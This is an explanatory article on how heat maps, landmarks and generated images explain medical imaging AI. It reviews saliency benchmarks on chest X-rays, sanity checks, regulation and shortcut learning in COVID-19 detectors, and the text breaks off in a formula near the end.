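# Visual explanations in clinical imaging AI: what heat maps, anatomical landmarks and predicted future images show doctors, and what they hide

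## What the pictures are for and how they can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) for medical imaging is software that takes a scan and returns a finding, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. Radiologists already use it to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes many of these programs as black boxes because they give a prediction without showing the reasons for it. Developers therefore often add a picture meant to explain the result. The picture's usefulness to a doctor depends mostly on whether it helps her tell a right answer from a wrong one.

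A clinic might X-ray a woman's sore knee, and a program might estimate a 0.82 probability that her osteoarthritis (the wearing down of the joint) will worsen within a year. The software could present this result in three ways.

A heat map lays colour over the X-ray, with red where the image mattered most to the output. A saliency method, most often Grad-CAM, calculates the scores that determine the colours. Here the red sits over the inner side of the joint. The map doesn't show which feature there affected the output (a narrow gap, a bony spur or the texture of the bone), or whether 0.82 is right.

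Landmarks are named anatomical points whose coordinates the model predicts. Rows of dots along the end of the thigh bone and the top of the shin bone show where the anatomy lies, and anyone can measure the gap between the two rows. The dots contain no forecast, and they explain the 0.82 only if the program calculated it from them.

A generated future image is a synthetic X-ray of the same knee a year later, with the gap a little narrower. It shows what the predicted change would look like, but a single image cannot show how likely that outcome is, what else might happen, or which features of today's scan led to the forecast. It is easy to confuse with a counterfactual image, which is a real scan that software alters until the model changes its answer. A counterfactual for this patient might widen the gap until the probability fell below one half, which would show how the model responds to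 the gap but not how her knee will look next year.

### From pixels to a probability

To a computer, a greyscale X-ray is a grid of brightness values. An image classifier passes the grid through a long series of layers. The early layers slide small filters across it, multiplying neighbouring values by stored numbers called weights and adding up the products, so that an edge or a bright spot yields a high value. Later layers combine those values into responses to larger patterns. By the end the network has boiled the image down to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The last step adds them up, each with its own weight, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

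z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 1.5 gives the 0.82 in the example. The software sets the weights during training by comparing its output with the known answer for thousands of images and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. This process can give weight to anything that predicts the label, even if it isn't a sign of disease. Aktas and colleagues cite detectors of collapsed lung that used a shortcut, relying on the chest drains doctors use to treat the condition.

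The list of numbers h is the image's position in a latent space, the compressed numerical form in which the model represents images. If h had only two numbers, one could plot every X-ray as a dot on paper, and images that the network treats alike would lie close together. The same is true with several hundred numbers, though nobody can draw the result. A single coordinate seldom matches anything a doctor would name.

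A generative model produces images instead of scoring them. In one common design, it learns to turn a latent position back into pixels. To predict future images, developers can train it on pairs of scans taken of the same patients at two dates, so that it learns how positions tend to shift over time. The software then finds the position of today's X-ray, shifts it and decodes the result into an image. Training pushes the output to resemble a real X-ray, so a realistic image is not evidence that the forecast is correct.

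### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the developers test the knee program on 200 patients whose later outcomes they know, and count any probability of 0.5 or more as a flag. The counts are invented.

| | Knee got worse | Knee did not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. Pairing each of the 50 worsening knees with each of the 150 others gives 7,500 pairs. If the worsening knee has the higher score in 6,750 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

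These figures describe a group. Of the 55 flagged patients, 15 are flagged falsely, and the proportion of false flags is much higher when the condition is rare. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 will deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 80 correct flags and 990 false ones. A doctor with one flagged patient wants to know whether that flag is correct. She can't determine this from the table, but it seems she might from a picture of the patient's own scan.

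### Three ways for a picture to be good

Aktas and colleagues separate two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a human expert. Explanations should also be judged on usefulness, meaning whether they improve the doctor's decisions, especially about when to overrule the program. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

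A heat map can colour each pixel by how much a tiny change in its brightness would change the network's score. Such a map is faithful, because it shows a true property of the network. On a deep network, however, it often looks like scattered speckle that matches no anatomy and gives the doctor nothing to act on.

Some methods would draw much the same smooth, plausible red patch over the joint whatever the model had learned, and a doctor cannot tell this by looking at the heat map. Aktas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Several widely used saliency methods kept producing similar heat maps, which mostly followed edges and textures in the image.

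A picture can be useful without depicting anything the classifier computed or resembling medical reasoning. For example, a separate program could put a hatched border around any scan unlike those in the training data. If the classifier errs more often on such scans, doctors can use the border to see which answers to distrust.

Developers usually measure plausibility, the easiest of the three. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the score cannot show whether the maps look less convincing when the model is wrong, which a doctor would need to know. Another method is to compare a map with an expert's outline of the disease. Aktas and colleagues report a test on mammograms in which the hottest point of the map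 fell inside the outline 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and less often for two related methods. A miss could mean that the map misrepresented the model, or that the model was responding to the wrong place. To test faithfulness, researchers remove the highlighted regions and check whether the model's score drops as it should.

Such testing has been rare. Aktas and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, of which 179 included some form of explanation and only one used a formal measure of its quality. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes 14 items for developers to report. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Clinicians rate whether an explanation is relevant, coherent and actionable, each on a separate four-point scale. Correctness and consistency are further items on the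 checklist. Brankovic and colleagues advise against reading much into a sum of the clinical ratings. They give the example of a long hospital stay, which is a sensible predictor that a patient will deteriorate but is not something a doctor can change.

### Pictures made afterwards, and pictures the result depends on

The heat map in the knee example is a post hoc explanation, meaning that the software made it after computing the probability of 0.82. Neither deleting the map nor an error in it would change that probability. The map also may not show when the probability is wrong.

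Landmarks, by contrast, can be part of the calculation that produces the answer. If the program calculates the width of the joint gap from the dots, a misplaced dot produces a wrong width, and a doctor who sees a dot off the bone knows that the measurement is bad. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It says that doctors need not follow every step inside a network when they can verify its output by eye, as with the traced outline of an organ, but that a diagnosis or a prognosis calls for much more explanation. Checking the landmarks verifies only the results calculated from them. If a program shows landmarks but computes a risk score directly from the pixels, the doctor can check the measurement but not the score. Generated future images raise the same issue. One system might calculate the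 risk from the synthetic scan while another only displays the scan beside the risk score, and the two screens could look identical.

Some critics reject post hoc explanation altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, because one that matched the model completely would be the model itself. She would have developers build models whose workings people can follow from the start. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) quote and dispute her view in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who are severe critics of the field, define completeness separately from faithfulness in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. A heat map could accurately show where the model responded while leaving out everything about how, though whether a given map does even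 that has to be tested.

### The case for showing them, and an objection

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), a systematic review, found that 14 of 16 articles on the subject stressed health professionals' need for an explanation of the output. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024), by Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, considers intensive care, where 71% of professionals in one survey either doubted that AI could be used reliably in decisions or were unsure. Abgrall and colleagues argue that doctors need explanations because they have to take responsibility for decisions and discuss them with patients and families. Explanations can also expose errors that accuracy figures don't reveal. They describe a model that predicted hospital deaths from patient records and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. In imaging, some clinics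 already use saliency maps as a quality check on software that reads chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

These purposes require different kinds of explanation. Catching the priest's visit took a faithful explanation, but a plausible one is enough to win a doctor's acceptance, even if it is misleading. A patient who consents because of a misleading picture is worse informed than one who saw no picture. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may raise clinicians' trust without making them better at telling correct output from incorrect.

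Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to using current explanation methods for individual patients. As *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument, explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but they cannot support a decision about one case. The user often cannot tell whether the explanation of that case is sensible, and falls back on intuition. In the knee example, the doctor sees red over the inner joint, thinks of lost cartilage, and attributes her own reasoning to the program.

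Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to certain kinds of data. When software singles out a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, each item has a clear meaning and a doctor can judge whether the output makes sense. They grant that images are different, because a pixel means nothing by itself. If a map highlights a region in which a doctor recognises a kidney, she cannot know that the model responded to the kidney. This concedes most of the objection for heat maps. Their remaining defence is that a doctor weighs an explanation against other evidence, as she already does with conflicting test results.

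Hatherley and colleagues respond that human experts' explanations often fail to match how they actually reached a judgment, yet medicine relies on them anyway. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor can question a colleague further but can't question a heat map. Their better evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone, and were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This shows that the maps were useful, but not that any single map justified any single decision. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge other studies in which explanations made people and software perform worse together, so the benefit has to be measured separately for each display.

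Ghassemi herself sees a use for explanations outside direct patient care. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a 2020 talk in which she argued for using them to audit models for flaws and bias, and for telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong. Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, now want domain experts to test and certify what AI systems produce instead of explaining it afterwards.

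### What regulators ask for

The main rules and principles in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union call for information that lets people use a device safely, but none requires a heat map or any other visual explanation.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that analyses medical images, however well its outputs are explained, because the statutory exemption for some decision-support software does not cover image analysis. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support the same way, and notes its heavier emphasis on transparency and on clinicians' independent review. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding joint principles on transparency. Under these principles, which Aktas and colleagues summarise, manufacturers should communicate a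 device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, along with information about the model's approach "where appropriate".

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires "sufficient transparency to enable users to interpret the system's output" (quoted by Abgrall and colleagues), along with instructions that cover human oversight and the system's limitations. Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and relies on documentation instead of mandating explanation tools. The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of a particular decision, but this right excludes medical devices. None of the high-risk duties binds device makers yet, because an amendment in force from 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI inside medical devices.

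The FDA may regulate generated images separately. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency defines these as devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or function. A product that displayed a synthetic image of a patient's future knee would seem to fit that definition. The paper suggests a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic, but it sets no requirements. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that patients, providers and device companies had sent the agency hundreds of comments.

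## Heat maps on chest X-rays compared with radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can outline most of what they find on a chest X-ray, such as a patch of pneumonia or fluid beside the lung. Researchers have compared heat maps with these outlines on hundreds of X-rays. Interpreting the results requires knowing how the software makes a heat map.

### Gradient saliency

The pixel-by-pixel map described earlier, which often comes out as speckle, is called gradient saliency. It plots the gradient of the network's score, meaning the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter:

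E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, S is the score, and E holds one value for each pixel. Suppose an image had only two pixels and the score were S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient would be (3, −2), because brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. The software often ignores the sign when it colours the pixels.

In a real network, the gradient differs from one image to the next and describes only the effect of tiny changes. A region can be decisive and still have a gradient near zero, because the network's response to it has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image, turning it into the real one in small steps, and adding up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, which reduces speckle. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values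 at each layer as it works backwards through the network, producing crisp pictures in which the anatomy is easy to recognise.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on a coarser scale. It uses the output of the last convolutional layer, the last part of the network that still preserves information about position. This output is a stack of feature maps, often several hundred. Each is a small grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

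The software first gives every feature map a weight. It calculates how much the score would change if the value in each cell rose slightly, and averages these gradients over the whole map:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and N is the number of cells. A positive weight αₖ means that the pattern raises the score, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The software then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

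L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Finally, it stretches the grid L to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In a simple example, a network has only two feature maps, each of 2 by 2 cells. Map A has a 4 in the top left, map B has a 2 in the bottom right, and every other cell is zero. If the gradients for map A are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. Map B has a weight of −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
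|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 × A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 × B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Negative values removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finished heat map has one red patch, in the top left. Grad-CAM's last step deleted the evidence against the diagnosis, which was as strong in the sum as the evidence for it. This could matter with a collapsed lung, which radiologists recognise partly because the normal lung pattern no longer reaches the edge of the rib cage. If a network treated a normal pattern there as evidence against a collapse, Grad-CAM would leave that evidence out of the heat map.

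Enlarging a Grad-CAM heat map to fit the X-ray hides how little detail the map contains. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) gives typical sizes of 14 by 14 cells for the map and 2,000 by 2,000 pixels for the X-ray, so each cell covers about 20,000 pixels. On an image 35 centimetres across, a cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, which is larger than many lung nodules. The software fills in the pixels between cells by blending neighbouring values, so the doctor sees smooth contours instead of large squares.

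Saporta and colleagues also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, a common step before colouring. A map that peaked at 2 and one that peaked at 200 would then be equally red at their peaks. The depth of the red shows which part of an image mattered most, but not how strong the evidence was.

### Seven saliency methods and three radiologists

Saporta and colleagues published their benchmark in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Their preprint, revised that July, describes tests on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They trained networks of three designs and drew heat maps for a separate test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. The maps covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, collapsed lung, lung lesions, and "support devices" such as pacemakers and tubes.

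The researchers tried Grad-CAM, its variants Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Occlusion. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the model's score falls. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally located the findings best, so they used that pairing for the main comparison.

Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Radiologists disagree about where a disease ends, so a heat map can't fairly be expected to match these outlines perfectly. Three other radiologists therefore outlined the same findings, knowing which were present, and their agreement with the reference served as a human benchmark.

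The study scored agreement in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. If a lesion fills 100 small squares and a heat map marks 300, including 80 of the lesion's, the total is 320 squares and the IoU is 80/320, or 0.25, even though the map covers most of the lesion. The hit rate, which the mammogram test also used, is more lenient because only the map's hottest point has to fall inside the outline.

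On average, the heat maps' IoU was 26.6% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and their hit rate was 29.4% below it (15.0% to 43.2%). These are relative differences, not percentage points. The maps did worst on lung lesions, where their IoU was 76.2% below the human benchmark and their hit rate was 65.9% below it.

The heat maps had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists for five of the ten findings, but a significantly higher one for atelectasis (loss of air from part of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, the maps' IoU was 56.1% higher, probably partly because the benchmark was weak. The radiologists' own IoU never exceeded 0.720 for any finding. The maps' hit rate was significantly worse for seven findings and significantly better for none.

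Most of these numbers come from conditions that favored the heat maps. The main comparison included only cases in which the network had correctly detected the finding, and the researchers averaged the maps of many trained networks. Maps from a single network had a lower IoU for all ten findings.

The size and shape of a finding explained part of the gap. Heat maps agreed better with the reference when a finding was large, and worse when it was elongated or irregular. When a patient had several separate areas of disease, the software often drew one large patch across all of them. The researchers support this with regressions, but describe the scaling of their measurements in two different ways, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its magnitude. In *SHAMSUL* (2023), another comparison on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM also marked much broader areas than the experts did for some diseases.

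Saporta and colleagues found that heat maps tended to match radiologists' outlines better when the network was more confident. Across 2,365 cases, the rank correlation between the network's predicted probability and the overlap (IoU) was 0.285, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ordering. The correlation was 0.690 for fluid around the lung and 0.734 for collapsed lung, though the figure for collapsed lung is based on only 11 cases. They suggest that heat maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction.

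Some of this correlation may come from the scoring. The analysis included false alarms, where the heat map has no radiologist's outline to overlap, so its IoU is zero. When the researchers analysed the full test set, they also blanked the heat map if the model's predicted probability fell below a cut-off, which gives an IoU of zero too. Doctors can already see the probability, and the correlation does not show that a heat map would help them spot confident predictions that are wrong.

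### What poor overlap proves

A network may correctly report a collapsed lung while its heat map covers the chest drain and misses the lung. Detectors of collapsed lung are known to rely on drains, so the map may accurately show what the network used. It would score badly against a radiologist's outline, yet a developer could learn more from it than from a map that matched the outline. Detectors of COVID-19 have used similar shortcuts.

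Saporta and colleagues acknowledge three possible explanations for poor overlap between heat maps and radiologists' outlines. The map may accurately show that the network responds to the wrong things, the map may be inaccurate even though the network responds to the right things, or the map may be inaccurate and the network may also respond to the wrong things. The second possibility worries them most, because it could lead developers to reject a good model. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. They conclude that heat maps should not be used to judge whether a network responds to the right place, although this is one of the main reasons for making them.

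The result for support devices shows how hard the scores are to interpret. The network detected these devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but its heat maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357, compared with a hit rate above 0.9 for the radiologists. Grad-CAM's cells may be too large to follow a thin tube. The network may also have needed only a short piece of wire to recognise a pacemaker, in which case an accurate map would leave most of the device uncoloured and match poorly with the radiologists' outline of the whole device.

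High overlap is also hard to interpret. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) made a dummy map by averaging the radiologists' markings from their training and validation images. The map was the same for every patient, whatever their own X-ray showed. They compared it with eight saliency methods on two public collections, one of 10,675 X-rays for collapsed lung and one of 14,863 for pneumonia.

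The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. The area summarises both over all possible cut-offs, and 1 is perfect. For collapsed lung, the dummy scored 0.142. Only one saliency method, XRAI, did significantly better, with 0.224. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the dummy. For pneumonia, the dummy scored 0.465, and again only XRAI beat it, with 0.519. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but colours whole regions of the image instead of separate pixels.

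A heat map can therefore score fairly well by marking the part of the chest where the disease usually occurs. Arun and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained to mark disease. One that outlines collapsed lungs scored 0.404, and one that draws boxes around pneumonia scored 0.596, both significantly better than every saliency method. They recommend such networks for showing doctors where an abnormality is. However, the resulting outlines and boxes don't show what the original classifier responded to, only where the second network locates the disease.

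Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays. By one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. This is good evidence that the maps are plausible, but a network could respond to the same area as a radiologist for a different reason.

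### Scrambling the network

Another approach leaves the radiologist out and tests the map against the network, as in the experiment with random weights mentioned earlier.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They scrambled the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, until nothing learned remained. In a separate run, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. In radiology, the label test would mean training a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heat maps matched those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how a scan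 relates to its diagnosis.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM, did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Both resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture without any training. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After scrambling, its positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but when the researchers ignored the signs, the shape of a bird was still easy to make out. Grad-CAM's pass also depended on the measure used. Its maps on a large photograph classifier stayed about as close to the originals, by one index of visual similarity, as those of the two methods that failed.

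Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on chest X-rays. A method passed if its map from the scrambled network was less similar to the original than two different patients' maps are to each other. Five of the eight methods failed for collapsed lung, and two failed for pneumonia. Six of the eight are shown here beside the 2018 results.

| Method | Everyday images, 2018 | Collapsed lung, 2020 | Pneumonia, 2020 |
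|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Failed | Failed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| XRAI | Not tested | Failed | Failed |

XRAI's maps overlapped most with the radiologists' markings, so anyone choosing a method by overlap alone would have picked it. But its maps changed too little when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. For pneumonia, two versions of SmoothGrad agreed better with the radiologists when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

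Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps for the same X-ray. On an index where 1 means identical, the similarity for collapsed lung ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two separately trained copies of the network that draws outlines scored 0.976. A low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because two networks can reach the same answer from different features. Still, it would be awkward in a clinic if a routine software update moved the highlighted area without changing the diagnosis.

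### Objections to the scrambling tests

Guided Backpropagation failed the scrambling test on everyday images but passed it on chest X-rays, which suggests that the result depends on more than the saliency method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes the failure to the choice of images. Adebayo and colleagues had used handwritten digits on blank backgrounds and photographs that mostly show one centred object. Even an untrained network responds to the only object in a picture, so an accurate map would highlight that object both before and after scrambling.

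To test this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map had to change. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Maps of the trained network marked only the espresso, while maps of an untrained network marked both pictures. This was true for both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient. They accept that a heat map must depend on the network, but object that the test can fail a good method on an easy task and may pass nearly every method on a better one.

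Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise would get an almost perfect score on the similarity index that such tests often use. Maps score well on these tests if they change, and random noise changes the most. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient therefore have an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

The other problem is that scrambling from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the experiment. If those layers have already filtered something out, such as the empty background of a photograph, later layers cannot respond to it, and an accurate map should leave it blank both before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer in one of these networks, its scores changed little, so an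 accurate map should have changed little too.

They also ran the removal test, blurring the highlighted regions instead of deleting them. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient methods, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse in the scrambling test. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, but they rank the methods differently.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a related experiment on chest X-rays, in which Grad-CAM did worse than revealing areas at random. The researchers revealed an image bit by bit, starting with the areas that a map ranked highest, and measured how soon the network's score recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, compared with 0.683 for the random order and 0.735 for a version of Integrated Gradients. The researchers still judged Grad-CAM's maps to be among the more focused and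 easier to understand, and they advise caution with the measure. A partly hidden X-ray is unlike the images used to train the network, so the network's score may shift for reasons unrelated to the map.

The scrambling test is best treated as a minimum requirement. If a map stays the same when scrambling changes the network and its answers, it can't explain those answers. A map that does change passes the test but may still be wrong in many other ways.

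### Newer networks

The networks in the studies by Saporta and Arun date from before 2020 and are all convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Many newer classifiers are transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all the patches at every stage. Transformers have brought new saliency methods, which also need testing.

Results so far are mixed. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 comparison of convolutional networks and transformers, tested LeGrad, a heat-map method designed for transformers. Scrambling only the network's last block changed its diagnosis for between one third and two thirds of the images, but the LeGrad maps hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93 between old and new. They did change when the researchers scrambled the whole network. A second method, which multiplies gradients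 by the network's internal responses much as Grad-CAM does, passed the test. The researchers note that no vet had checked whether any of the maps marked a lesion.

Some designers build the map into the network instead of calculating it afterwards. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer of this kind, and its maps changed considerably when the researchers scrambled its weights. *MedicalPatchNet* is a chest X-ray classifier that assesses patches separately and combines the results, so its map shows part of the actual calculation. Its mean AUC was 0.907 over the ten findings in the Saporta benchmark, against 0.908 for a conventional network, and 0.902 against 0.911 over all 14 CheXpert labels. Building in the map therefore reduced accuracy very little. The map would still mark a chest drain if the network had learned to rely on one, but the developer could be more confident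 that the drain was the reason for the prediction.

*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, published in 2026, comes closer to testing whether a heat map can warn of an error. It evaluated a network that outlines lesions on MRI scans. In 47 patients, it measured the share of the heat map's total weight that fell inside the true lesion and compared this with the accuracy of the network's outline. The rank correlation was 0.405, so more of the heat tended to fall outside the lesion when the outline was poor. A doctor might treat a diffuse map as a reason to doubt the outline. But the correlation is moderate, and the calculation used the true lesion outline, which the doctor would not have.

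Vision-language models take an image and produce text. Some can write a report on a chest X-ray and add the coordinates of a box around each finding. Researchers can score these boxes by IoU, just as they score heat maps. The model generates the box in the same way as the words, and the box is evidence of what the model can locate, but it does not establish that the model used that area to reach its diagnosis. Testing this would require covering the area and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

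### Heat maps in products

Hospitals already use software with displays of this kind. Saporta and colleagues name Annalise.ai, Lunit and Qure.ai as large vendors whose chest X-ray products, as of 2022, showed doctors where a finding was. They describe the technique only as localisation, which could mean either a heat map calculated from a classifier or an outline from a network trained to draw one. The two can look the same on a screen. A developer can measure the accuracy of a trained outline directly, and a doctor can reasonably read it as a claim about where the disease is. When a heat map highlights the wrong place, either the network or the map may be at fault.

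Saporta and colleagues accept heat maps as a tool for developing and studying models, but do not yet consider them reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. They warn that a heat map that highlights the wrong area could do harm by encouraging doctors to rely too much on the software or by making them distrust a correct result. Their benchmark measured neither effect, because no doctor in it used a heat map to make a diagnosis.

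## COVID-19 detectors that read the wrong signs

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in much the same way and concluded that most of the accuracy came from shortcuts. Heat maps helped them find these, which is good evidence that the maps can be useful. But the researchers also had to test the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, edit individual images by hand, and train a second kind of network to redraw them.

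### Where the X-rays came from

COVID-19 was new and X-rays of it were scarce, so developers often took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built such a dataset, with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The positive ones came from a public repository of X-rays gathered from websites and the figures of scientific articles. It held 408 images, 312 of them from patients with COVID-19.

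Almost anything that differed between the two collections therefore predicted the label. The cue could be the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, the way the image was cropped, or an arrow drawn on it for an article. The researchers call this near worst-case confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that it lets a network learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

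The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset, which came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital with 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested every network on both.

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
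| American hospital and public repository | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on X-rays from elsewhere. The second lost about 60%, even though its training data had looked more uniform.

The direction of the X-ray beam shows how this can happen. In the Valencia data, the beam passed from front to back in 58.1% of the positive X-rays but only 4.7% of the negative ones. A program that ignored the lungs and flagged every front-to-back image would reach a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 95%, for an AUC of about 0.77. In the other dataset, the same rule would do worse than guessing because the pattern was reversed, with 40% of the American hospital's images taken from front to back and 26% of the repository's.

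A fall in AUC doesn't prove that a network used shortcuts, because the disease might look different in the two datasets. Published articles tend to show X-rays with obvious signs of COVID-19, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers repeated the experiment, counting a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The AUC on the other dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74. Simpler networks had the same problem.

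A network can also do well on outside data without having learned to recognise the disease. The patients' shoulders sat higher in the positive images of both datasets, so a network that relied on shoulder position would keep some of its misleading accuracy at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues also showed that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the beam, still worked on outside data. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the COVID-19 networks' performance. This is a reasonable inference, but the AUCs don't measure that share directly.

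### What the heat maps highlighted

The researchers drew their heat maps with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients. Instead of starting from a blank image, the method starts from many real ones, here COVID-negative X-rays from the training data, and averages the results:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

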